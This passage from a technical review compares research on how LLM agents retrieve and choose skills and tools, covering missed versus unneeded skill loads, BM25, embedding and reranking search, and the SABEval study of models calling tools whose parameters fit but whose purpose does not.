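The formula doesn't establish causes, because the runs that loaded nothing may involve different jobs from the runs that loaded gold skills. With the largest library, for instance, Sonnet loaded nothing in only about ten runs and passed 80% of them, presumably because those jobs were easy for it. If Haiku tends to skip skills on jobs it would fail anyway, the formula attributes some of those failures to skipping.

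### Why SRA-Bench seems to show the opposite

Su and colleagues found that agents loaded skills when none of the available ones suited the task, while the other two teams found that agents ignored suitable skills. The three teams' experiments differ in several ways.

| | Su and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Song and Wei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold skill on the list | On 84% of tasks | Always | Always |
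| Other skills on the list | The closest matches from a keyword search | A random draw, unrelated to the task | Skills written for other SkillsBench jobs |
| Length of the list | 50 | Up to about 1,000 | Up to 202 |
| Task | Mostly single questions | Long jobs with files and a terminal | Long jobs with files and a terminal |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that neither Liu and colleagues nor Song and Wei gave an agent a list with nothing relevant on it. An agent that always loads something useless when given such a list could have done perfectly well in both experiments. Their results show that agents miss skills, but they can't show that over-invocation is rare.

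Misses also outnumber wrong loads by about three to one, by one count, in SRA-Bench, the benchmark used to support the opposite view. Across the eight models, there were about 12,200 cases in which a model had failed a task on its own, had a gold skill on its list, and loaded nothing. In about 3,900 cases, a model loaded skills but none of them was gold, whether or not a gold one was available.

That ratio depends on how often the search finds a gold skill. It usually did on SRA-Bench, so agents had many chances to miss one and few chances to load a skill when none fit. At the same error rates, wrong loads would outnumber misses if fewer than about 45% of tasks had a gold skill on the list. Misses are probably the bigger problem for a company whose library covers most of what its staff ask for, but wrong loads may well be the bigger problem for an agent that searches a public marketplace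 for unusual requests.

### Close distractors and long jobs

The choice of distractors could explain why wrong loads were so rare in Liu and colleagues' experiments. A random marketplace skill usually has nothing to do with cruise control, so it is easy to reject. The skills on an SRA-Bench list are there because they share words with the question. To test the effect of similarity, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Agent Skills*, asked agents to choose skills for SkillsBench jobs from pools of 100, without doing the jobs. On average, 62.2% of GPT-5.4's choices were gold with random distractors, compared with 31.9% when the distractors resembled the gold skill. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 77.4% to 55.4%.

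Longer jobs could explain some of the misses. An agent with a terminal and a folder of files can start work at once, and every step gives it something else to process. In SRA-Bench, five of the eight models loaded skills less often on ToolQA, where they must query databases and search tools, than on any other dataset. Qwen3-235B loaded a skill on 1.5% of ToolQA tasks and 88.2% of the Python tasks. These results only suggest that length matters, because ToolQA also differs from the other datasets in subject matter.

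List length is a weaker explanation for the difference. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, agents loaded no skills in 27% of runs when the list included 100 irrelevant ones. The SRA-Bench models chose from lists half as long, yet loaded no skills on 63% of the tasks with a gold skill. The higher rate may be partly because a model can often answer a single question from memory. The models also differ, and several of those on SRA-Bench are small or old. But GPT-5.4 was tested in both studies and left about half or more of the available gold skills unread in each, which suggests that the two studies' results on missed skills don't conflict much.

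### A precision of 3%

One result seems to contradict the claim that agents rarely load wrong skills. Jiang and colleagues also had agents do SkillsBench tasks with the whole pool of skills available. As the pool grew from 5 skills to 100, the precision of the skills agents used fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Taken at face value, this means nearly all the skills they used from the 100-skill pool were distractors.

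But Liu and colleagues tested the same two models on SkillsBench jobs with 1,000 irrelevant skills and measured precisions of 100% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 82.7% for GPT-5.4. Most of the disagreement probably comes from how the two teams counted. Jiang and colleagues put the skills in the agent's working environment and counted a skill as used if the agent had "inspected or invoked" it, so a single command that prints every skill file could count as using all 100. They also gave a run that used no skills a precision of zero, whereas Liu and colleagues left such runs out of the average.

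Gemini's numbers fit this explanation closely. In pools of 100, its runs included the gold skill about two-thirds of the time, with a precision of 0.7%, as would happen if two-thirds of the runs opened all 100 skills and the rest opened none. The same calculation roughly matches its average results for pools of 10, 20 and 50. GPT-5.4's precision was somewhat higher, between 2.7% and 8.1% in pools of 100, which could mean that it opened a dozen or so files per run or that it read everything in most runs. Either way, the 3.3% figure is weak evidence of how well agents judge which skill to follow. The extra reading also did no visible harm, since average task success went from 36.4% to 39.3% as the pools grew.

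### An experiment that would settle more of it

A few researchers have tested some of the missing cases. Su and colleagues ran a version of their benchmark that always included the gold skill alongside two, four or eight close distractors, but they reported only the accuracy of the answers, not what the agents loaded. *SkillAny* (2026) describes a system that learns skills for web tasks. The system sometimes retrieves only loosely related skills because its library has nothing suitable, a case the SkillsBench experiments leave out. The paper reports that the agent typically ignores these skills, but it gives no count.

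*SKILL-USE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two errors directly, because it tested for both missed skills and unneeded ones in one harness, the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers gave agents realistic jobs and libraries of up to 30 skills, with randomly chosen distractors. In most runs that failed to use the right skill, the agent loaded nothing, and wrong picks stayed below a few percent. The researchers then wrote 53 tasks that shared a topic with a skill but didn't require its procedure, such as a note about a warehouse inventory. Six models behaved alike on 44 of these. On the other nine, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each loaded the unneeded skill seven times, and GLM-5.1 did so twice.

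Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also loaded the right skill on about 97% of the ordinary tasks, against 32% for GLM-5.1. So the models that missed the fewest needed skills also loaded the most unneeded ones. The models seem to differ more in how readily they load skills than in how well they judge which ones they need, although nine tasks are too few to be sure. The unneeded skills were also on the right topic, so the test is milder than one in which no listed skill fits the task.

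A fuller experiment would give each agent the same long jobs with four different lists of 50 skills: the gold skills among random distractors, the gold skills among close distractors, random distractors alone, and close distractors alone. It would record every skill the agent opened, then repeat the test with the agent only choosing skills, not doing the jobs. If close distractors cause useless loads, agents should load many skills from the list of close distractors alone and few from the list of random ones alone. If agents ignore both of those lists, over-invocation on SRA-Bench is probably due more to its short questions or its prompt. If agents miss the gold skills equally often among random and close distractors, but find them when they only have to choose, then doing the job is what distracts them.

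## The view that better retrieval would close most of the gap

In the experiments on missed skills, every list included the gold skills. Real searches often fail to find them, and some researchers think most of the loss occurs at this step. An agent that receives five unsuitable skills can only ignore or misuse them, so on this view retrieval should be improved first.

Good evidence supports this view, within limits. On SRA-Bench, the gold skill raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 53.3% to 67.5%. The top result of a BM25 search raised it only to 56.2%, but when a language model reranked the results first, it reached 62.6%. Newer methods come even closer to the gold-skill score. But nearly all of these results come from tasks whose gold skill is somewhere in the library, so they don't show what better search would do for an agent whose library has nothing suitable.

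### One request, three kinds of search

*SkillReason* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to keep an industrial robot arm on a stable trajectory when its payload changes often. Suppose the library has a general skill for trajectory tracking and a specialized one for controlling machines with uncertain dynamics. The user needs the specialized skill, because an arm carrying a heavier part responds differently to the same command, but the user never mentions dynamics or uncertainty in the request.

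BM25 adds up a score for each word $t$ in the request $q$ that also occurs in the skill $s$:

$$\text{BM25}(q,s)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,s)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,s)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|s|/L\right)}$$

$f(t,s)$ is the number of times the word $t$ occurs in the skill $s$, $\text{IDF}(t)$ is larger for rarer words, and $|s|/L$ is the skill's length relative to the average. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit the credit for repeated words and for long texts. The general skill scores well because it contains "trajectory" and "tracking". The specialized skill may contain neither word and score close to zero.

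An embedding search ranks the skills by the cosine similarity between each skill's embedding vector and the request's. It can connect "payload" with "load" or "mass", so it would probably rank both skills fairly high. The general one may still come first, since most of the request is about trajectories. Developers can compute the skill vectors in advance, which makes the search fast, but the embedding model never processes the request and a skill together.

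A reranker reads the task and each candidate skill together, then reorders the candidates returned by a faster search. A language model doing this job can work out that a changing payload alters the arm's dynamics, and move the specialized skill to the top. Reading a whole library this way would take too long. In Su and colleagues' experiments, the model reranked only BM25's first 50 results, so it could not recover a skill that BM25 had ranked lower.

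### What each search finds on SRA-Bench

The table shows the share of tasks on which each method ranked a gold skill first. The embedding model is BGE, which is general-purpose and widely used. The bottom row is an average calculated from the published scores, weighted by the number of tasks.

| Dataset | BM25 | Embeddings (BGE) | BM25 reranked by Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 57.2% | 66.8% | 75.4% |
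| LogicBench | 12.0% | 4.1% | 30.9% |
| ToolQA | 7.0% | 32.2% | 56.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 29.3% | 41.4% | 92.3% |
| CHAMP | 20.6% | 13.5% | 34.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 61.7% | 54.0% | 70.7% |
| All tasks | 31% | 39% | 65% |

Reranking helps on every dataset, but results vary widely between them. A TheoremQA question often shares technical vocabulary with its theorem. A LogicBench question might be about whether someone took an umbrella, while its gold skill describes a rule of inference, so the two share almost no words or subject matter. *SkillBrowser* reports the same difficulty. Even its own search tool, given the original question, found only 31.7% of LogicBench's gold skills in its first five results.

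Word matching can probably do better on ToolQA than BM25's 7.0%. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Skill2Query*, ran BM25 on the same tasks and library. It put the gold skill first on 46.2% of ToolQA tasks when they indexed the full text of each skill, but on only 5.5% when they indexed just the names. On the other three datasets they tested, their full-text results were within four percentage points of Su and colleagues'. The ToolQA figure may therefore depend on how each team prepared the text, and better indexing may meet some of the apparent need for more sophisticated search.

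### How much of the distance each search covers

To compare methods, take the improvement over no skill as a share of the improvement from the gold skill:

$$\text{share covered}=\frac{\text{accuracy with search}-\text{accuracy with no skill}}{\text{accuracy with gold skill}-\text{accuracy with no skill}}$$

Giving Qwen3-235B the gold skill adds 14.2 points. BM25 adds 2.9 points, or 20% of that gain, and reranking adds 9.3, or 65%. The percentages are similar for the other models Su and colleagues tested.

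| Model | No skill | Gold skill | Covered by BM25 | Covered by embeddings | Covered by reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 29.8% | 44.5% | 20% | 35% | 65% |
| Llama-70B | 47.8% | 64.4% | 30% | 29% | 63% |
| Mistral-24B | 43.4% | 63.2% | 26% | 25% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.8% | 61.6% | 29% | 39% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.8% | 67.2% | 21% | 29% | 67% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3% | 67.5% | 20% | 24% | 65% |

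In these tests, the harness pasted the top-ranked skill into the prompt, so the model could not choose whether to load it. When that skill is wrong, the model may do worse than with no skill. On LogicBench, where BM25's top result was usually wrong, Qwen3-235B scored 76.1% with no skill and 72.8% with the retrieved one.

Whether the reranking result supports the search view depends partly on whether reranking counts as search. Zhou and colleagues class choosing among candidates as selection, not retrieval, and reranking only changes which of BM25's 50 candidates comes first. The model that reranked the skills also did the task, so people who think models judge skills well when asked to do only that can cite the same 65% as evidence.

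### SkillReason: inferring the capability a request requires

SkillReason tries to build some of a reranker's understanding into the embedding. Jiang, Lin and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write training requests for skills, each with a chain of reasoning about the capabilities it required. For the robot arm, that reasoning would include the inference that a changing payload changes the arm's dynamics. Filtering left 30,000 examples.

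An embedding model was trained to find the right skill both with and without the reasoning, and to make its ranking without the reasoning match its ranking with it. The model then wrote its own reasoning, making eight attempts per request, and was rewarded for attempts that raised the right skill's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong skill. When a user searches, the model only encodes the request and writes no reasoning, so the search stays fast.

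The smaller version of SkillReason (0.6 billion parameters) found 88.2% of gold skills in its first ten results on SRA-Bench, compared with 63.8% for the model it started from. The 4-billion-parameter version found 91.6%. Jiang, Lin and colleagues then added a reranker they had trained and pasted the top result into the prompt. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 54.3% with no skill to 69.0%, against 70.3% with the gold skill. The retrieved skill therefore gave 92% of the gain that the gold skill gave, and for the other four models they tested the share ranged from 92% to 101%. Their baselines differ from Su and colleagues' because they weighted the six datasets equally.

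This is the best evidence for the search view. On these tasks, a model that receives the top result does almost as well as one that receives the gold skill. Ding and colleagues came similarly close to the gold-skill result on TheoremQA with a search model trained on example requests written for each skill. GPT-5.4 solved 80.1% of the tasks with no skill, 83.5% with the top result and 84.1% with the gold skill. But TheoremQA is one of the easier datasets to search, and ordinary BM25 already raised GPT-5.4's score to 82.7%.

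Retrieval is harder when requests are vague. Jiang, Lin and colleagues also built a benchmark of 3,729 short requests that state a goal without describing the method, and a library of 61,228 skills. Their best system ranked the target skill first for 60.9% of these requests. Some apparent errors were suitable alternatives, and counting them as correct raised the share of correct first results by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points across the search methods the researchers rechecked.

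### SkillDreamer: imagining the steps before searching

A long job may need several skills that its description doesn't mention. *Imagine Before Acting* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillDreamer, which uses a language model to work out what a job will involve before searching for skills. In the paper's example, writing a report based on legal documents might require parsing the files, extracting the relevant evidence and composing the text.

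The language model lists up to five capabilities the job requires and writes an imaginary skill file for each. SkillDreamer then compares every real skill $s_i$ with both the original request $q$ and the imaginary skill $\tilde{s}_j$:

$$d_{ij}=2\,\text{sim}(q,s_i)+\text{sim}(\tilde{s}_j,s_i)$$

It keeps the 20 best matches for each capability and reranks them, using BM25 to favor those that contain important terms from the request. It builds the final list from the best skill for each capability, then the next best for each, so that one capability can't fill the list. The imaginary skills serve only as search queries.

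Liu, Yang and colleagues tested this on SkillUsage, a version of SkillsBench with about 34,000 skills in its library. The share of gold skills that appeared in the first five results rose from 52.7% to 60.4%, and on SRA-Bench it rose from 57.9% to 66.1%. The imaginary skills had to supplement the original request, because searching SkillUsage with them alone found only 48.9% of the gold skills.

The agents' success rates improved much less than the search did. The middle two columns show agents that received five retrieved skills and decided for themselves whether to load them.

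| Agent's model | No skills | Ordinary search | SkillDreamer's search | Gold skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 48.1% | 49.7% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.5% | 37.1% | 38.5% | 46.3% |

With SkillDreamer's search, DeepSeek-V4-Flash loaded a skill on only 54.8% of tasks. Adding an instruction to reassess which capability it needed as it worked raised that rate to 77.4%. The instruction also raised its success rate by 2.9 points to 41.4%, twice the gain from the better search. For GPT-5.5, the search added more, 1.6 points against 0.9 for the instruction. With only 84 tasks, these differences are too small to rank the two fixes. But they suggest that SRA-Bench, where the harness pastes in the top result, overstates what better search alone would do for an agent that chooses its own skills.

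### SkillFlow: when the library may have nothing to offer

The libraries in these tests all contained skills that matched the tasks. Li, Tagkopoulos and Tagkopoulos (2025), in *SkillFlow*, also tested search on tasks without matching skills. Their system searches a library of 35,129 community skills in four stages. An embedding search picks 1,000 candidates. A small reranker cuts these to 100 based on the start of each skill's text, and a larger one cuts them to ten based on more of the text. GPT-4o-mini then chooses up to five.

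For SkillsBench, Li and colleagues added the gold skills to the library. Retrieved skills raised GPT-5-mini's success rate from 9.2% to 16.4%, compared with 19.5% when it was given the gold skills. They describe this as 84% of the gold-skill ceiling, but that figure includes tasks the agent would have completed anyway. By the measure used above, retrieval closed 70% of the gap for GPT-5-mini and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

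Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks in a command-line environment, has no gold skills. GPT-5-mini used at least one retrieved skill on 70.1% of these tasks, yet its success rate was 31.8%, compared with 34.8% without skills, a difference that was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues conclude that the library's quality and coverage are the main limit. They also found that SkillsBench's gold skills were about 2.5 times as likely as community skills to include runnable scripts.

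Better retrieval might plausibly close most of the gap, but results on Terminal-Bench can't establish this. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether the library lacked useful skills or the search missed them. Even a relevant skill may bring no benefit.

The usage rates fit poorly with the view that better retrieval would close most of the gap. GPT-5-mini was somewhat selective on SkillsBench, where it opened 42% of the gold skills it was offered and 17% of the others. But it used retrieved skills on 68.8% of SkillsBench tasks and about as often on Terminal-Bench, where they didn't help and the library wasn't guaranteed to contain matching skills.

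### A ranked list always has a first item

If a task requires controlling a robot arm and the library has no skill for that, better ranking only changes which unsuitable skill comes first. The results that favor the search view rarely cover this case. Every SRA-Bench task has a gold skill in the library, and Jiang, Lin and colleagues wrote each of their test requests to match a particular skill. Recall can't measure the problem either, because its denominator is zero when no gold skill exists.

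Defenders of the search view can reply that a search system doesn't have to return its best match. It can set a minimum score $\theta$ and return only the skills that reach it:

$$K_\theta=\{s : r(q,s)\geq\theta\}$$

If no skill scores above the threshold, the list is empty. For a threshold to work well, a score has to mean roughly the same thing for every request. Ideally the scores would be calibrated, so that 80% of the skills with a score of 0.8 suit the request. If the right skill for one request scores 0.62 and the best unsuitable skill for another scores 0.66, no single threshold can keep the right skill and reject the unsuitable one.

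Ordinary search scores don't have this property. BM25 adds a term for every matching word, so longer requests tend to produce higher scores. Embedding models often learn from a loss like the one in SkillReason:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{h(q,s^+)/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{h(q,s)/\tau}}$$

Here $h$ is the similarity score, $s^+$ is the right skill and $\tau$ is a constant. Adding the same amount to every skill's score for one request multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change. Training therefore rewards the model for scoring the right skill above the others, but not for giving it any particular score. SkillDreamer's reranking step discards even more information by rescaling each measure of similarity so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0, even if the best one is a poor match.

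There is little evidence so far that calibration or thresholds solve the problem for skills. *SkillSight* (2026) corrects search scores for generic text that many skills share. In one test, giving credit for exact matches on distinctive words raised an embedding search's recall at 10 from 66.0% to 79.8%. That is a large gain in ranking, but recall doesn't measure whether the scores can be used to tell when no skill fits. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) uses BM25 as a gate against off-topic requests. Such a gate could also block the specialized robot skill, which shares few words with the request. *SkillBrowser* also has a minimum score, chosen by trying several values on a development set. Unless that set included requests the library couldn't meet, it couldn't be used to test directly whether the threshold rejects what it should.

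SkillFlow's final stage comes closest to a real test, because GPT-4o-mini could reject every candidate. The system returned at least one skill for 92.2% of SkillsBench tasks and 87.5% of Terminal-Bench tasks, so it rejected every candidate only slightly more often on Terminal-Bench, where the library had no gold skills. Li and colleagues then added a filter for skills that offer specific guidance beyond what the model already knows. With this filter, GPT-5-mini's success rate on Terminal-Bench was 34.9%, almost the same as with no skills. Filtering can also make results worse when good skills are available. On SkillsBench, GPT-4o-mini's selection reduced the share of gold skills in the first five results from 49.9% to 45.5%.

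## Whether models check a tool's purpose or only its form

If a library has no tool for a request, a search may still return one that takes the same inputs but does a different job. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues tested five small open-weight models on such tools. With a randomly chosen tool, no model made a wrong call in more than 0.16% of cases. The rate reached 41.9% when the details in the request fit the tool's parameters, and 90.4% with four more matching parameters.

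Structural alignment bias is a tendency to call a tool because the request supplies values for its parameters, even though the tool serves another purpose. The experiments on this bias show convincingly that the fit of the parameters influences the tested models. Every model still rejected most of the tools in the basic version of the test, so the experiments don't show that the models ignore purpose.

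### A Nintendo tool for a PlayStation question

In the paper's main example, a user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale on the Canadian PlayStation Store. The only available tool checks whether a Nintendo Switch game is on sale. Its two parameters are the game's title and the region, and the request includes both. A call would look valid but check the wrong store. The model should instead tell the user that it has no tool for PlayStation games.

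Let $f_t$ be the function of tool $t$ and $g_q$ the user's goal in request $q$. The tool is semantically irrelevant if its function doesn't help achieve the goal, written $f_t \not\equiv g_q$. Let $A_q$ be the set of details in the request and $P_t$ the tool's set of parameters. Structural alignment is then

$$b_{t,q}=\mathbb{I}(A_q\cong P_t)$$

The indicator $b_{t,q}$ equals 1 if the details and parameters match one to one, with none of either left unmatched, and 0 otherwise. Here "Spider-Man: Miles Morales" matches the title parameter and "Canadian" matches the region, so $b_{t,q}=1$ even though the tool is irrelevant.

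The definition treats "PlayStation" as part of the goal. If it counted as a detail, the tool would have no parameter for it and the alignment would fail. A tool with a parameter for the console would make the mismatch much easier to spot, but many real tools have their service's name built in.

### How SABEval works

Liu, Lin and colleagues built a dataset called SABEval to separate a tool's purpose from its form. They took tools from two function-calling benchmarks, BFCL and ACEBench, and turned each into a template. For example, a tool that looks up a basketball player by name became a template for looking up an athlete, with a blank for the sport. Filling the blank with basketball, soccer or cricket gives sibling tools that have the same parameters but can't replace one another.

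GPT-4o then wrote at least five requests for each tool. Each request had to name the sport and give a value for every parameter. The researchers paired requests written for one tool with a sibling tool, so a model might receive a question about a cricketer and a tool for soccer players. With 101 templates, ten sibling pairs per template and five requests per pair, the basic set has 5,050 cases. The right tool is never available, so every call is an error.

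Four larger versions add one, two, three or four parameters to each template, along with matching details in the requests. The measure is the tool invocation rate:

$$\text{TIR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\left(\arg\max_{w}P(w\mid q_i,t_i)=w_{\text{tool}}\right)$$

Here $w_{\text{tool}}$ is the token that begins a tool call. The rate is the share of the $N$ cases in which that token is the model's most likely first output, so measuring it doesn't require generating full replies.

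| Model | Random tool | Sibling tool | Sibling tool, four parameters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.0% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.9% | 90.4% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.7% | 71.5% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.5% | 40.0% |

ToolACE and Watt-Tool are both versions of Llama-3.1-8B that their developers trained further for tool use. Watt-Tool made far fewer wrong calls than ToolACE, so the bias evidently depends on training as well as size.

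The jump between the first two columns doesn't measure the effect of parameters alone, because a random tool differs from the request in subject as well as form, while a Switch tool is at least about video games. The rise in the last column is better evidence, because the subjects stay the same as the parameters increase. But the requests also get longer and more specific, which might itself make models more likely to call a tool.

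### Changing the parameters and nothing else

Liu, Lin and colleagues therefore kept each request and the tool's purpose fixed, and changed one parameter. In the Switch example, they could replace the region with an option to include downloadable extras, remove the region, or keep it and add the new option. Each change breaks the one-to-one match. They used the version of SABEval with one added parameter, and the rates for the Qwen3 models were:

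| Tool's parameters | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All match the request | 60.4% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| One added | 52.9% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 55.4% |
| One removed | 33.8% | 26.1% | 35.3% | 41.5% |
| One replaced | 32.1% | 23.2% | 29.9% | 34.5% |

Replacing a parameter had an even larger effect on Watt-Tool, cutting its wrong calls by 83%. A model might avoid a tool with a parameter it can't fill, even if the tool is the right one, because it would have to guess a value or ask the user. This could explain the modest effect of adding a parameter, but not the effect of removing one, since the model then has all the values it needs. So the fit between request and parameters seems to cause many of the wrong calls.

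A complete parameter match doesn't cause all of the wrong calls. When one of the wrong tool's parameters was replaced, the Qwen3 models still called that tool in 23% to 35% of cases, far more often than they called random tools. The tool's other parameters still fit, and it still dealt with a similar subject, so the experiment can't separate the effects of those two factors.

Another test showed that similar wording alone can't explain the bias. Suppose a user wants hiking shoes for a man whose feet roll inward, and the tool recommends sandals and has parameters for foot condition and gender. The researchers removed the gender parameter and changed the description to "male sandals". This made the description more similar to the request but left the model with one fewer parameter to fill. When they moved four details from parameters into the description this way, the average similarity score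 between tool and request rose from 52 to 63 out of 100, but Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls fell from 83.1% to 57.1%.

The 57.1% figure is still well above the 34.3% in the basic set, where the tools have the same number of parameters. The other four models show the same pattern. Matching details apparently encourage calls even when they appear in the description, although the longer requests could instead explain the increase.

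### Tracing the decision through attention

Liu, Lin and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that produce these decisions. The attention heads in a language model's layers carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The attention weight $\alpha^h_{i,j}$ controls how much information head $h$ carries from position $j$ to position $i$. Their method, contrastive attention attribution, finds the weights that most affect whether the model calls a tool or refuses.

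It begins by scoring how strongly a model leans toward a call on an input $x$, which contains the tool and the request:

$$m_{\text{str}}(x)=\log P(w_{\text{tool}}\mid x)-\max_{w\in R}\log P(w\mid x),\qquad m_{\text{sem}}(x)=-m_{\text{str}}(x)$$

$R$ is a short list of words that usually begin a refusal, such as "I" and "The". A high $m_{\text{str}}$ favors a call, and a high $m_{\text{sem}}$ favors a refusal.

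The importance of a weight is the amount by which the score would fall if that weight were zero:

$$I(m,\alpha,x)=m(x)-m(x\mid\alpha=0)\approx\alpha\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial\alpha}$$

Testing every weight separately would take too long. The approximation on the right estimates them all from one forward and one backward pass through the model.

Prompts also vary in length, so position 50 might fall in the tool's definition in one case and in the request in another. The method divides each prompt into labeled sections, such as the tool definition, the request and the instructions for formatting a call. For each head, it adds up the importance of the weights between each pair of sections and averages the totals over many cases.

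The last step compares pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. To find a semantic pathway, the researchers took cases where the model rejected the wrong tool but called the right one when they swapped it in. To find a structural pathway, they took cases where the model called the wrong tool but refused after they replaced one parameter. They scaled the importance scores, subtracted those of the altered cases from those of the originals, and kept the connections with the largest differences. For Qwen3-8B, they kept 23 connections in each pathway.

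In Qwen3-8B, many of the semantic connections lead into the user's request, where the model seems to compare the request with the tool. The structural connections include strong attention from the end of the prompt to the formatting instructions, a pattern that ToolACE and Watt-Tool don't share.

The structural pathway was stronger when models made wrong calls, and the semantic pathway was stronger when they refused. This pattern is partly built into the method, which selected the structural connections from wrong calls and the semantic ones from refusals. A better test is to change the strength of each pathway and measure the effect on the model's decisions. As expected, strengthening the semantic connections reduced wrong calls, and strengthening the structural ones increased them.

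### Rebalancing the two pathways

The proposed fix multiplies the semantic attention weights by 1.1 to 1.5 and the structural ones by 0.5 to 0.9. Liu, Lin and colleagues chose the multipliers for each model on separate validation data, balancing wrong calls against failures to call the right tool. They then tested the models on tools they had not used to find the pathways. ACEBench measures ordinary tool use, meaning whether a model picks the right tool or tools and fills in the parameters correctly.

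| Model | Wrong calls, basic set | Wrong calls, four parameters added | ACEBench, one tool | ACEBench, several tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6% → 8.3% | 89.8% → 36.0% | 65 → 63 | 60 → 61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4% → 4.3% | 82.4% → 11.1% | 71 → 67 | 62 → 66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% → 5.6% | 91.0% → 21.2% | 68 → 68 | 62 → 63 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0% → 3.4% | 68.0% → 11.5% | 90 → 89 | 81 → 79 |
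| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7% → 2.5% | 39.5% → 12.7% | 84 → 83 | 76 → 75 |

Wrong calls fell from about 56% to 11% on average across all models and all five versions of SABEval, the reported 80% relative reduction. Performance on ordinary tool use dropped by at most four points for any model.

It matters that this loss is small, because a fix could also reduce wrong calls by making a model reluctant to call any tool. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, had this problem when they adjusted the output of selected neurons. On Qwen3-14B, calls made when no tool was available fell from 42.0% to 2.3%, but correct calls also fell, from 76.7% to 58.1%. They got better results by intervening only when a detector predicted a wrong or missed call. With this method, wrong calls across six models fell from 13.1% to 2.6%, while correct calls rose from 68.9% to 83.1%.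 Other researchers have built similar detectors for whether a request needs a tool at all.

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to point out when no tool can be used. Liu, Lin and colleagues report that this instruction lowered wrong calls by 11 percentage points on average, and by about 19 points for the three Qwen3 models. The overall average includes ToolACE and Watt-Tool, whose standard prompts already contain almost the same sentence, and repeating it made almost no difference. Prompting is therefore more useful than the overall average suggests, though Qwen3-14B still called 24.3% of the wrong tools in the basic set.

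Adding a full example of a correct refusal to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's wrong calls in the basic set from 30.4% to 63.7%. Fine-tuning worked better than rebalancing, with 1.4% wrong calls. However, the training examples came from SABEval itself, and the paper gives no ACEBench result for the fine-tuned model. Rebalancing requires access to the model's internal attention weights, so developers can't apply it to a closed model that they use through its maker's servers.

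### Reasoning and larger models

Liu, Lin and colleagues ran their main experiments with Qwen3's thinking mode off, so the models did not write out their reasoning before answering. In an appendix, they turned thinking mode on for a sample of about 250 cases. The rate of wrong calls fell from 47.2% to 30.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 50.8% to 29.2% for Qwen3-14B. Replacing a parameter still roughly halved the remaining errors, so the models were still sensitive to form. Larger size didn't help within this family. Qwen3-32B, tested without reasoning, had the highest rate of wrong calls of the four Qwen3 models, at 62.2%.

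Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, found that reasoning increased models' error rates on a benchmark of 296 requests that need a specific tool but offer an unsuitable one instead. With thinking on, the error rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 46.6% to 50.7% for Qwen3-32B.

The two teams probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Yin and colleagues used a language-model judge that also counted replies that invented a more suitable tool. SABEval checks only for a tool call, so a model that rejected the Switch tool and then made up a PlayStation result in plain text would pass. Ke and colleagues also counted calls. Like Liu, Lin and colleagues, they found fewer wrong calls with thinking on, although the models then missed more of the calls they needed to make. Reasoning may make models less likely to call the wrong tool without making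 them more likely to report that they lack the right one.

The closest evidence for larger models and longer lists of tools comes from *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), which tested models on problems that require several function calls. Irrelevant functions hurt most models' performance most when they shared variables with the required functions. Unconnected functions had mixed effects, improving GPT-5's performance and worsening Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This suggests that misleading inputs can reduce the performance of large models too. But the right functions were also available, so the test measured confusion between options, not the ability to reject them all. Neither experiment covers the strongest models of late 2026.

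Liu, Lin and colleagues leave open whether the bias comes from general pretraining or from later training in tool use. Some evidence points to the later stage. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks with rewards for success, its errors with unsuitable tools rose from 54.7% to 63.6%, and to 100% when the training also required it to reason before acting. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that a small model called a function on almost everything after training that penalized only refusals. These experiments show that training can make models call tools too readily, but they didn't test whether it makes them rely more on matching parameters.

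### What random pairs miss

The SABEval results support Ross and colleagues' objection that unrelated tools are too easy to reject. On a benchmark built from random pairs of questions and tools, a model can pass by noticing that a weather question contains no inputs for a currency converter, without checking what the converter is for. When an agent's search fails, the tool it finds is usually harder to reject, such as the Switch tool for a PlayStation question.

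*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that adding unrelated tools makes a selection test only slightly harder. Expanding the list of functions from 2 to 64 with unrelated ones lowered the system's accuracy by only 0.3 points, and none of its 29 wrong choices was an added function. On a separate set of 100 cases, where the system had to judge whether a function applied at all, its accuracy was only 52.0%, compared with 98.4% for choosing between functions.

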